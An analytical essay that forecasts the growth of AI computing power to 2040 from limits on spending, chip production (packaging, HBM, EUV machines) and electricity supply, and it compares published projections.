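AI already uses nearly all CoWoS packaging capacity, so growth has come from new plants rather than from capacity taken from other customers. Using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, capacity was about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research projected an increase to 100,000 in 2026, which would slow annual growth to 1.4×, from 2.6× in 2024 and 1.9× in 2025. But that projection dates from early 2026 or before, and TSMC may well beat it.

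Packaging capacity was still short in July 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). TSMC's management welcomed competitors in packaging, because more capacity elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. Packaging chips is much simpler than making them, so Patel does not expect it to limit chip production for long. The nearly fivefold growth in packaging capacity over two years supports his view.

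Memory is harder. HBM is stacked DRAM, the working memory also found in phones and computers. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM. It needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the next version, HBM4, may need nearly four times as much. Each gigabyte of HBM therefore takes up wafer area that could have produced three or four gigabytes of memory for phones and laptops.

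Ordinary DRAM would be a poor substitute for HBM, because an accelerator spends much of its time fetching data. By Patel's figures, one HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge delivers at most about 0.13, so the processor would sit idle waiting for data.

Patel says consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, so AI could make another one-off gain by taking some of their supply. High prices are causing this shift. He estimates that DRAM went from $3–4 a gigabyte to about $12 in a year, adding about $100 to the cost of an iPhone. SemiAnalysis expects smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to perhaps 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be of cheap phones, which contain less memory, so phone makers' demand for DRAM would fall by a smaller percentage than sales.

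*Semicon China 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports a forecast that the memory market will grow from $151 billion in 2025 to $464 billion in 2026. Few new fabs have opened, so higher prices must explain most of the increase. Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). Buyers of AI chips are paying these higher prices. Patel puts memory at about 30% of Big Tech's capital expenditure in 2026. If memory prices doubled again and nothing else changed, a fixed budget would buy 23% less computing power.

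The shortage goes back to 2023, when memory makers were losing money. They built almost no new fabs for three or four years. Even after demand recovered, Patel says, it took about a year for prices to rise and another three to six months for construction to start. The companies have since increased output from their existing buildings, and Micron has bought a Taiwanese fab that made older chips. Once the new fabs open, prices should rise more slowly or fall, unless AI demand has grown even faster by then.

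### The lithography ceiling

Only ASML sells the machines that print the finest layers of a circuit with extreme-ultraviolet light. Each machine makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and mirrors direct it onto the wafer in the pattern of the circuit. Patel expects these machines to become the tightest limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029, and he calculates a ceiling for 2030 from the number of machines.

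It takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin chips. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per machine in a year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

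machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He counts 250–300 machines already in use and expects ASML's output to rise from about 70 in 2026 to 100 in 2030, for a total of roughly 700. Those machines could make the chips for 200 gigawatts of data centres a year if none of them made chips for phones or PCs.

By the same ratio, about 275 machines can supply chips for 79 gigawatts of data centres a year. Patel expects America to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which again puts AI's present share at about a quarter.

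ASML's plans now exceed his forecast. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the company will raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and again in 2028, and that this still won't meet demand. If ASML makes 65 machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 122 a year from 2028 to 2030, about 790 will be in use at the end of 2030, enough for 226 gigawatts. If output keeps growing 30% a year after 2028, there will be enough for 260 gigawatts. The ceiling rises only modestly because so many of the machines that will be in use in 2030 are already installed or on order.

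These calculations leave out improvements in the machines. ASML is upgrading installed machines and selling faster models, so the true ceiling is probably higher. The calculations also omit the months it takes to assemble and test a new machine at the customer's site, which lowers the ceiling.

The number of machines also indicates how fast chip output can grow once AI's share stops rising. On these assumptions, the number of machines grows by 25% in 2027, 29% in 2028 and 18–29% in 2030. Any gain in speed is additional. Chen reports a broader forecast of 17% annual growth for the foundry business, in which companies such as TSMC make chips to order.

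But the ceiling for 2030 is much higher than companies can probably afford. A gigawatt costs about $50 billion, so 226 gigawatts would cost over $11 trillion. The consensus forecast of $2 trillion for hyperscaler spending would buy only 40 gigawatts at that price. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* allows for cheaper and more efficient chips and arrives at 66 gigawatts, still less than a third of the ceiling. Money would therefore limit the buildout well before EUV capacity did, unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster. Patel's argument applies to the most ambitious plans for 2030, but it gives no reason to expect a more ordinary buildout to slow.

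Chip production matters more over the next two years because buyers have the money, but AI chips have to compete for wafers and memory from fabs whose capacity is largely fixed.

### What money can change

Chip factories cost little compared with what buyers pay for the chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts TSMC's total capital expenditure over five years at $150 billion. If a fifth of this served Nvidia, about $6 billion a year in factory costs supported some $200 billion of its annual revenue. Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for three years of TSMC's entire capital expenditure. Dean and his co-author call this gap a "fab capex overhang" and conclude that buyers could pay suppliers to expand.

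The cost of lithography supports them. The 17 EUV machines that ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026 cost about $270 million each on average. Making the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre takes 3.5 machines, which together cost less than $1 billion, or 2% of the cost of the data centre, and can go on making chips for years. Buyers could therefore afford to pay twice as much for the machines, which would raise the cost of the data centre by about 2% at most.

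Money is already having some effect. According to Patel, Nvidia secured much of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by placing non-cancellable orders earlier than its rivals. ASML now asks customers for large down payments. In July it announced its 30% increase for 2028, and by October it was looking for ways to exceed that figure.

But it takes time to turn money into chips. ASML broke ground on its new site in September 2026 and expects to finish the first phase in 2029. By Wei's figures, a fab that TSMC decides to build now would reach mass production between late 2029 and late 2031. Large payments made today can therefore raise chip output only a little before 2029, but quite a lot in the early 2030s.

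Patel doubts that even ASML could expand much faster, because it depends on thousands of suppliers. Each machine needs about 18 special mirrors and lenses, made by a small group of experts at Zeiss in Germany. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that neither Zeiss nor the rest of the supply chain was the limiting factor. Fouquet has better information than Patel, but he also has a reason to reassure shareholders.

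An older plan is a reason for some caution, because a capacity target doesn't guarantee output. In 2022, ASML planned capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025–2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were at an annual rate of 68. This doesn't prove that ASML failed to expand, since customers may not have ordered enough machines earlier on.

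None of the ways around the shortage looks quick. Companies could make AI chips in older 7 nm fabs, which don't need EUV machines, but each chip would do less work, and a model spread over more of them would lose time moving data between them. Patel thinks China will probably be making its own older types of lithography machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, but not yet EUV machines in large numbers. Chinese supply could matter much more by 2035.

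### Why chip makers are cautious

In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget at $60–64 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Analysts expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027, according to 张. That would be about 21% more than in 2026, a smaller increase than any of the forecasts for AI spending that year. SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC has underestimated AI demand for years. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the buildout began.

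TSMC has good reasons not to rush to build fabs. *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom* (van Gerven, 2025) traces the industry's restraint to earlier booms that ended badly. A half-empty fab costs nearly as much as a full one, and its owner has to keep it full for many years. Most of the banks that forecast AI spending expect it to level off around 2028, before a fab ordered today could reach full production. TSMC already earns a comfortable gross margin of about 66% without taking that risk.

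Wei said in October that TSMC was being "prudent" in planning for 2027, referring to weak consumer markets, where expensive components are hurting sales. If AI demand fell while consumer demand was still weak, TSMC would have no other customers to fill its fabs. The rising share of wafers going to AI therefore makes each additional fab a riskier investment.

This caution makes a later shortage more likely if AI revenue keeps growing, and a glut less likely if AI revenue disappoints. Either way, it spreads growth in chip production over more years. Fabs that open around 2030 would continue to add capacity after AI spending had slowed.

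### How much better chips will get

If spending levels off, improvements in price-performance become the main source of growth. *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) uses an Epoch AI estimate of about 1.4× a year after inflation and checks it against two generations of Nvidia systems. With servers, networks and buildings included, computing power of 10¹⁵ operations a second cost about $45,000 with H100 chips. With Blackwell chips two years later it cost about $22,000:

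(45,000 ÷ 22,000)^(1/2) ≈ 1.4

This rate is lower than the recent 49% a year for chips alone. At 1.4× a year and with flat spending, annual additions would grow 29-fold in ten years. According to the essay, the computing power of the largest training systems was on course to grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4× a year, repeating that increase would take until about 2050.

The trend may not last. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, and a fab can fit more of them on a wafer. But below a certain voltage, transistors leak current even when they are off, and thinner wires have more resistance. So a growing share of a chip's energy goes to moving data and cooling the chip. New processes also cost more per wafer. According to Patel, lithography rose from about 17% of the cost of an advanced wafer around 2014 to 30%.

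Physics allows chips to become much more energy-efficient than they are now. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws up to 700 watts for about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is over 200 million times the minimum for one bit, but each operation involves many bits, so the real margin is far smaller, though still large. Ordinary transistors will stop improving well before they reach that limit, but nobody knows exactly when. TSMC has improvements planned for at least the next few years. It expects to start mass production of its A14 process in 2028 and to adopt a more precise kind of EUV machine in 2030.

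Some of the recent gain came from doing AI arithmetic with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which cannot go much further.

Chip designers can also improve performance with the same transistors by using better layouts, faster connections and larger packages. TSMC is developing packages nearly three times as large as its current ones. These changes can speed up real workloads by much more than the increase in peak speed suggests. Patel says that Blackwell chips have about 20 times the previous generation's throughput on some models at the same response speed, although the two generations use closely related manufacturing processes. But many such gains can't be repeated, and larger packages use more silicon and memory.

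At 1.2× a year rather than 1.4×, flat spending would buy six times as much additional computing power after ten years, instead of 29 times. Growth seems more likely to continue at 1.4× a year until about 2030 and then slow gradually than to stop suddenly or stay at that rate for decades.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* approached the same problem from the factories' side. In his estimate, AI chip production grows 1.65× a year while it is taking over existing capacity, then about 1.3×. Performance per area of silicon grows by 1.2× in the long run:

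1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 1.56

That is close to what flat or slowly growing spending would buy. His production figure is near the top of the range for EUV machines, so reaching it would probably require chip makers to keep investing. If production grew at 1.18×, annual additions would grow by about 1.4×.

### A single gain from lower margins

Nvidia and other designers charge far more for AI chips than the chips cost to make. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the logic dies, memory, packaging and other parts in four designers' 2025 chips cost about $53 billion. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year. The two figures don't cover exactly the same chips, but they imply that components make up about 27% of the price.

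If competition or weak demand reduced the designers' gross margin to 50%, those chips would cost $106 billion, or 46% less. Chips make up 60–70% of the cost of a data centre, so the total cost would fall by about 30%. A dollar would then buy 1.4 times as much computing power, equivalent to one extra year of progress.

Even a much larger cut in margins would not change the long-run trend. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the avoidable margin at no more than 60% of total system cost. Removing all of it would multiply price-performance by 2.5, equivalent to a little under three years of improvement at 1.4× a year. Google, which designs its own chips, already has some of this saving.

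Chip designers may not be the first to lose their margins, either. Memory makers have raised prices sharply, and ASML plans increases in 2027 and 2028, so suppliers could take some of the margin that Nvidia gives up. While factory capacity limits supply, lower chip prices only change who earns the profit, because buyers can't get more chips. Margins are likely to fall when supply catches up with demand. If that happens because spending has levelled off, lower prices will soften the slowdown in computing growth for a year or two.

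## Judging how much power and how many sites can be had

Chip factories could supply chips for far more data centres by 2030 than companies can probably afford. Electricity may also limit the buildout, because power plants and transmission lines usually take longer to build than data centres. To judge whether it will, a forecaster has to estimate how many gigawatts the chips will need and compare that with what grids and private generators can deliver.

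### From chips to gigawatts

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh.

Nvidia rates each Blackwell GPU in its GB200 servers at up to 1,200 watts, but that is less than half of the power the site needs. Epoch AI multiplies by 1.53 for the other parts of the server, by 1.14 for the switches and other equipment outside it, and by 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses at peak load:

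1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2,900 W

A million of these GPUs therefore need about 2.9 GW. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so they need 1.2 GW per million H100-equivalents. With the same overheads, a million actual H100s would need 1.7 GW. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, an average of 1.5 GW per million H100-equivalents.

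Data centres use less energy over a year than these capacities suggest, because they rarely run at full load. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that American data centres use half of their grid connections' capacity on average. At that rate, a million Blackwell GPUs use about 13 TWh a year:

2.9 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.5 ≈ 12,700 GWh

The average load is uncertain. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80% of their computing capacity, but that servers answering users' requests will reach only 20% by 2030 because their owners must install enough for the busiest hours. Assuming 30% instead of 20%, and a higher power draw when idle, raises their forecast of electricity use by American data centres in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh for the same machines.

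### How much efficiency helps

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware does about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year. At that rate, a gigawatt of new chips in 2030 would do 5.4 times as much computing as one in 2025. But on the figures above, the step from the H100 to Blackwell, which took about two years, improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.46, or about 20% a year.

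The table shows how much power the world's AI chips would need at the end of 2030 on three growth paths. Annual additions grow 2.5× a year on the current trend, 1.8× if spending follows the analysts' consensus, and 1.5× if spending stays flat. The calculation starts from 30 GW at the end of 2025, with 16 GW added that year, and excludes retirements.

| Growth in annual additions | No efficiency gain | 20% a year | 40% a year |
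|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2,600 GW | 1,200 GW | 650 GW |
| 1.8× | 670 GW | 350 GW | 210 GW |
| 1.5× | 350 GW | 190 GW | 130 GW |

On the current trend, AI would need 650 GW, roughly half the capacity of all American power plants today, even with fast efficiency gains. The slower paths need far less. Efficiency matters about as much as spending, since flat spending with slow efficiency gains needs nearly as much power as consensus spending with fast gains.

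### Comparing the forecasts for 2030

Published forecasts are hard to compare because they measure different things. The International Energy Agency's 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, covers all the world's data centres, including those that run websites and ordinary business software. So does a forecast by the research firm Gartner, reported in TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*. The consultancy Bain (2025) projects the power needed for computing but does not clearly separate AI from other uses. For AI alone, Epoch AI gave figures in 2025 that it considered plausible, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extends the recent American trend. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, cites an older extrapolation by the research institute RAND.

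| Source | Region | Coverage | Capacity in 2030 | Energy used in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | All data centres | – | 950 TWh |
| Gartner (TechRadar) | World | All data centres | 290 GW | 1,200 TWh |
| Bain | World | Computing | 200 GW | – |
| Epoch AI | World | AI | over 100 GW | – |
| RAND (ITU) | World | AI | up to 327 GW | – |
| Smith and colleagues | US | All data centres | 148 GW of grid connections | 649 TWh |
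| Bain | US | Computing | 100 GW | – |
| Epoch AI | US | AI | over 50 GW | – |
| Ostrovsky | US | AI | 100 GW | – |

*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) gives enough detail to work out AI's part of the IEA forecast. In that forecast, AI-focused data centres triple their electricity consumption by 2030, while conventional ones use 40% more. For the total to rise from 485 to 950 TWh, AI's consumption must rise from about 170 to about 510 TWh. If AI data centres run at half load on average, that takes about 115 GW of capacity, close to the lowest figure in the efficiency table. Gartner expects AI to use more power than conventional servers from 2027, so AI should account for over 145 GW of Gartner's 290 GW.

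Smith and colleagues expect American data centres alone to use two-thirds as much power in 2030 as the IEA forecasts for the whole world. America's share was about 46% in 2024, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Smith and colleagues start from forecast chip shipments, assume that all custom AI chips go to America, and leave out power shortages. The IEA expects shortages to restrain growth until 2030 and sees more room for growth afterwards. Part of the gap therefore comes from the effect the IEA expects shortages to have.

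A range of 100–200 GW worldwide for AI alone seems reasonable and is consistent with JPMorgan's forecast of 151 GW built between 2027 and 2031. An AMD executive quoted by Chen put demand at about 700 GW, but that would require the current growth trend to continue through 2030, which the companies' finances make unlikely.

### Spare capacity that runs out

Power companies build enough plants for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so many plants stand partly idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres used 0.25% less electricity a year by partly shutting down at peak times, the American grid would have 76 GW to spare for them. That equals a complete shutdown of 22 hours a year. A Duke University report described by the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the grid could take roughly 100 GW of new data centres without new plants or lines. Using this spare capacity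 may be the largest one-off gain in power.

The US grid has almost no room left for data centres that keep running during peak demand. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) estimate how much firm capacity, meaning output the grid can count on at peak demand, remains after accounting for existing customers and required reserves. They expect none to remain by 2027. They also doubt that flexible operation will spread quickly, because of commercial and regulatory obstacles.

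Reopened and existing plants offer smaller gains. Microsoft has a 20-year contract for power from a reactor at Three Mile Island, according to KubeDojo's *The Energy Grid Collision*. The reactor has to restart first, and OraCore's *AI’s real bottleneck is power, not chips* does not expect that before 2027. Few other closed reactors are fit to reopen. Amazon plans a 1.2 GW data centre beside the working Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. Using an existing plant may be quicker than building one, but it takes power that other customers could have used.

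Developers also took the easiest sites early. Data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

### New supply, its cost and its lead time

The costs of small turbines, engines and fuel cells below come from Pandey and colleagues, and the lead time for large gas plants comes from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The nuclear lead times come from the technology writer Azhar. The nuclear cost is for the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, over $30 billion for about 2.2 GW.

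The solar figure in the table is an illustration, based on assumed installed costs of $1 billion per gigawatt of panels and $0.2 billion per gigawatt-hour of batteries. Panels in Texas produce about 20% of their maximum output on average, so supplying a steady gigawatt takes 5 GW of panels, plus about 18 GWh of batteries for the night.

| Source of power | Cost per GW | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | $1.5–2.0 billion | 1–3 years |
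| Gas engines | $1.7–2.0 billion | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cells | $3–4 billion | Weeks to install after delivery |
| Large combined-cycle gas plants | – | 4–6 years |
| Solar with batteries | ~$8.6 billion | About 5 years with a grid connection, less without |
| New nuclear plants | ~$15 billion | Over 10 years in America, 7 or less in China |

A data centre with its own power plant also needs spare generators. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants must be 30–70% larger than the demand they serve. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a 200-megawatt data centre needs 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, which is 43% more capacity than its demand. With that much spare capacity, a reliable gigawatt from engines would cost $2.4–2.9 billion.

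Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the American grid to add only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to over 20 GW by the end of the decade. It will also add more than 20 GW each of solar panels and batteries a year, but these contribute little at peak times. As solar spreads, the hours of greatest shortage move to the evening, when panels produce nothing. Four-hour batteries help with short evening shortages, but once there are enough batteries to cover those, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

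Like TSMC, turbine makers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of turbines a year, and Siemens Energy plans to go from about 20 GW to over 30 GW by 2028–2030. GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, just before the market collapsed, and the lean years that followed have made both companies wary. Four Western firms make most of the turbine blades, and they are even more exposed to a downturn than the turbine makers.

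Forecasters disagree widely about how much power data centres will generate on site. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in America. Kauf counts 47 GW of American projects, but only about a fifth have started clearing land or building. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, think on-site plants will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, with annual equipment sales passing 50 GW by 2029. They also expect America to add 84 GW of data centres in 2030. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $4.2 trillion, twice the consensus forecast for hyperscaler spending.

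But the IEA's figure may be too low. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Microsoft alone signed contracts for over 5 GW of on-site capacity in the first part of 2026. Google, long reluctant to burn gas on site, is installing 930 MW of turbines at one campus.

On these figures, the American grid would gain 85–90 GW of firm capacity from 2026 to 2030. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres will account for a third of growth in electricity demand to 2030, while McKinsey's *Powering AI* puts their share at about three-quarters over the next decade. If data centres get a matching share of the new capacity, they would have roughly 30–65 GW. Adding the IEA's figure for on-site gas brings the total to about 45–90 GW.

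America had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If between half and three-quarters of new AI capacity is built there, flat spending would require 50–75 GW by 2030 and consensus spending 90–135 GW, even with efficiency improving by 40% a year. New supply could probably support flat spending. Consensus spending would also need flexible data centres, much more on-site power or more building abroad.

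### Queues, shortages and local opposition

NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centres planned for 2026 face delays or cancellation. It attributes this to a shortage of electrical equipment. Transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, used to take 24–30 months to arrive and now take four or five years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for the large transformers used at power plants at three to four years. They consider reports of delays overblown and expect 21 GW of new American data centres in 2026. The two totals evidently cover different projects, and the lower one is hard to interpret because the report groups delayed data centres, which still open, with cancelled ones.

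In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month in late 2025, but only a little over one gigawatt had won approval in the previous year. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, now studies large requests in batches, under rules that took effect in July 2026. A site with its own new generators can open sooner if it accepts a limit on what it draws from the grid, such as 100 megawatts for a 1,000-megawatt data centre.

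The Ohio utility AEP has paused all new data-centre connections. In mid-2024 it had requests for 35 GW, but 68% came from developers who did not control the land. Such queues greatly overstate real demand, because developers apply to several utilities for the same project. The extra requests still slow everyone down, because grid engineers have to study them. New power plants wait too, and Works in Progress reports that their median wait for a grid connection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

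Residents object to higher electricity bills, pollution and land use. Some places have imposed moratoria on data centres, and by August 2026 opponents were challenging these moratoria in court, according to a headline listed by Faster, Please!. A refusal often just moves the project elsewhere. When xAI could not get a power plant approved in Tennessee in time, it built one across the border in Mississippi.

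Companies can also build in other countries. Azhar notes that China added 355 GW of generating capacity in 2023, compared with 29 GW in America. But China lacks efficient chips, according to an analysis translated by ruima, so its power cannot easily make up for an American shortage. The Gulf states offer energy and money, but the IEA warns that data centres in conflict zones have come under attack.

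### Whether power is the binding limit

*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power the significant binding constraint on AI progress. The argument is based more on how long it takes to add power than on a lack of energy. Nvidia releases new chips every year or two, while Bain says new power supply can take four years or longer. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* therefore judges sites by "speed-to-power", or how soon they can get electricity for their chips.

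Ostrovsky argues that supply will probably follow demand, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power. The figures support this. Gas engines that reliably supply a gigawatt cost about 5% as much as the data centre they serve. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud company earns $10–12 billion a year from that gigawatt, so three months of revenue would pay for the engines. Electricity for a gigawatt running all year costs under $0.9 billion, even at $100 a megawatt-hour.

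Paying more can get one buyer large turbines or transformers before another, but it can't immediately increase the number available. It can bring in other equipment, though. A maker of ship engines and a supersonic jet company have won orders from data-centre developers, and by the end of 2025, 12 suppliers each had orders for over 400 megawatts of on-site generation in America. xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. Buyers can also accept less reliable power. Many of Meta's new data centres have no backup generators and are meant to run 99% of the time.

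America has met faster growth in electricity demand before, Axios (2026) points out, although the amounts are much larger now. Power shortages will probably delay many American projects until 2028 or 2029, when more gas plants open. After that, money looks more likely than power to limit growth, because the flat and consensus spending paths require far less power than the current trend.

### Telling a delay from a ceiling

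A delay postpones growth, while a ceiling slows it. If the compute stock is planned to grow 2.5× a year and every project opens a year late, the stock stays 60% below plan but still grows at the same rate. Under a ceiling, companies would connect about the same number of gigawatts each year, however much they were willing to pay.

A forecaster should count the data centres that are running, because announcements and queues could look the same on both paths. So far, the growth in running capacity fits the delayed path better. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

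The gap between chips sold and chips in use would give an early warning of a power shortage. It now seems to be one or two quarters of sales. If it grew to a year of sales because chips were waiting for electricity, power would be limiting computing directly.

Equipment prices would help identify the cause of a slowdown. If new capacity stopped growing for two or three years while turbines and transformers became more expensive, that would point to a ceiling on power. If it stopped growing while prices fell, weak demand or a lack of money would be the likelier explanation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues already report a surge in turbines available for resale, which would be surprising if power were about to impose a lasting ceiling.

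## Projecting computing power to 2040

A projection to 2040 has to combine the limits on money, chips and power. Forecasters have started from what companies can spend, what factories can make, or how long ever larger projects take. Forecasts of all three kinds show growth slowing around the end of the decade, but most of them cover one company's computing power or its largest training system. The world's stock of AI chips follows a different path because it also includes chips bought in earlier years.

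### Starting from budgets or from factories

Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028*, started from the budgets for the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. For 2026, Nesov expected a site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips and 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. That is about 160 times as much in four years:

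160^(1/4) ≈ 3.55

By his estimates, the cost of such a system was rising 2.35× a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which he thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought companies could not pay unless AI had become far more capable by then. Six years of growth at 3.55× give the 2,000-fold increase he expected by 2028. Once budgets stop rising, only price-performance is left, and at 1.4× a year it takes until about 2050 to repeat that increase:

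ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

The commenter romeo, who helped write AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, started from chip factories. He multiplied the yearly growth in computing power per square millimetre of chip, in the area of AI chips produced, and in the share of those chips used for one training run. Until about 2028, this gives 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.3× a year, close to Nesov's figure. In his projection, the share then stops rising and the other two factors slow to their long-run rates of 1.2× and 1.3×, for combined growth of 1.56× a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase from 2028 takes 17 years, until 2045.

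Nesov also reached 2045 after he dropped the assumption of flat budgets. He noted that the largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, while a hyperscaler could now afford about $80 billion a year. He assumed that annual budgets would triple by 2050 and that one system could absorb two years of spending. Such a system would cost $840 billion, six times as much as the 2028 system, which shortens the timeline by about five years. Romeo agreed and put their shared estimate at roughly 1.55× growth a year, which he broke down in Nesov's terms as 1.1× for spending and 1.4× for price-performance.

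His comparison with the dot-com boom soon went out of date, because Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, the largest investor's spending has grown about 11% a year since 2000. This supports the figure of 1.1×, although it compares one boom with another and leaves out the slump between them. Nesov expects a painful contraction in the early 2030s, then faster growth from a lower level.

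The agreement on 1.55× deserves little confidence, since the two reached it in conversation and it is sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. Romeo conceded that both of his factors might be 1.2×, which would push the date back to about 2049. He later estimated that price-performance would improve 1.4× a year until 2045, partly because falling profit margins at Nvidia would make chips four times cheaper. Nesov objected that Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. Removing all of it would multiply price-performance by 1.33, not 4, and would lower romeo's estimate to about 1.33× a year.

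Another commenter raised the more basic problem that chips have improved because companies spent more on research every year, and much of that money now comes from AI. If spending on AI chips levels off, research budgets may level off too, and the improvements could nearly stop. Nesov replied that research takes many years to reach products, so the money spent in the 2020s may keep chips improving through the 2030s. That seems right for the early 2030s, but a steady 1.4× is harder to defend for 2040.

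### Adding the delays of larger projects

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing power would slow even if investors had enough money. A lab can rent up to $30 million of computing power almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Acquiring $300 billion of computing power may require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Because nobody knows what such sums will earn, investors prefer to expand in steps and see the return on each before paying for the next. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

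Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars in a little over five years:

ln (1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

With longer lead times, they move the date from around 2030 to around 2035. The increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 tenfold steps, so one extra year for each would delay it only to 2032 or 2033. The delays have to accumulate to produce 2035. Suppose OpenAI grows 2.2× in what would once have been a year, and each such step takes longer by the amount that lead times have lengthened since 2025. The extra time rises from nothing to 1.8 years, an average of 0.91 years over 5.3 steps:

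5.3 × 0.91 ≈ 4.8 years

This reproduces their date. But they also write that lead times might grow by four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which doesn't match the one-year growth they use elsewhere. The stock reaches a trillion dollars in about 2034 if lead times grow by eight months per tenfold increase, and in 2032 if they grow by four.

Edelman doesn't seem to apply the rule consistently. In their podcast, Sevilla and Edelman expect the largest training run to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and Sevilla suggests a further hundredfold increase by 2034. That would mean growth of 3.2× a year, faster than the 2.5–3× they expect this decade. Edelman's version of the rule in the podcast adds one year for the first tenfold increase and two for the second, which would put the hundredfold increase over the 2030 level in 2037 or 2038.

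The rule applies to the total computing power a lab owns or rents. For a year or two, a lab can still enlarge its training runs by giving them a bigger share of that total. Companies can also shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have the money, or by putting up several buildings at once. Lead times are a good reason to expect growth to slow gradually, but the size of their effect is too uncertain to date the slowdown to within a few years.

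### From annual additions to the stock

A forecast of spending gives annual additions, which have to be added up to get the stock:

additions this year = additions last year × growth in spending × growth in price-performance

stock this year = stock last year + additions this year − retirements

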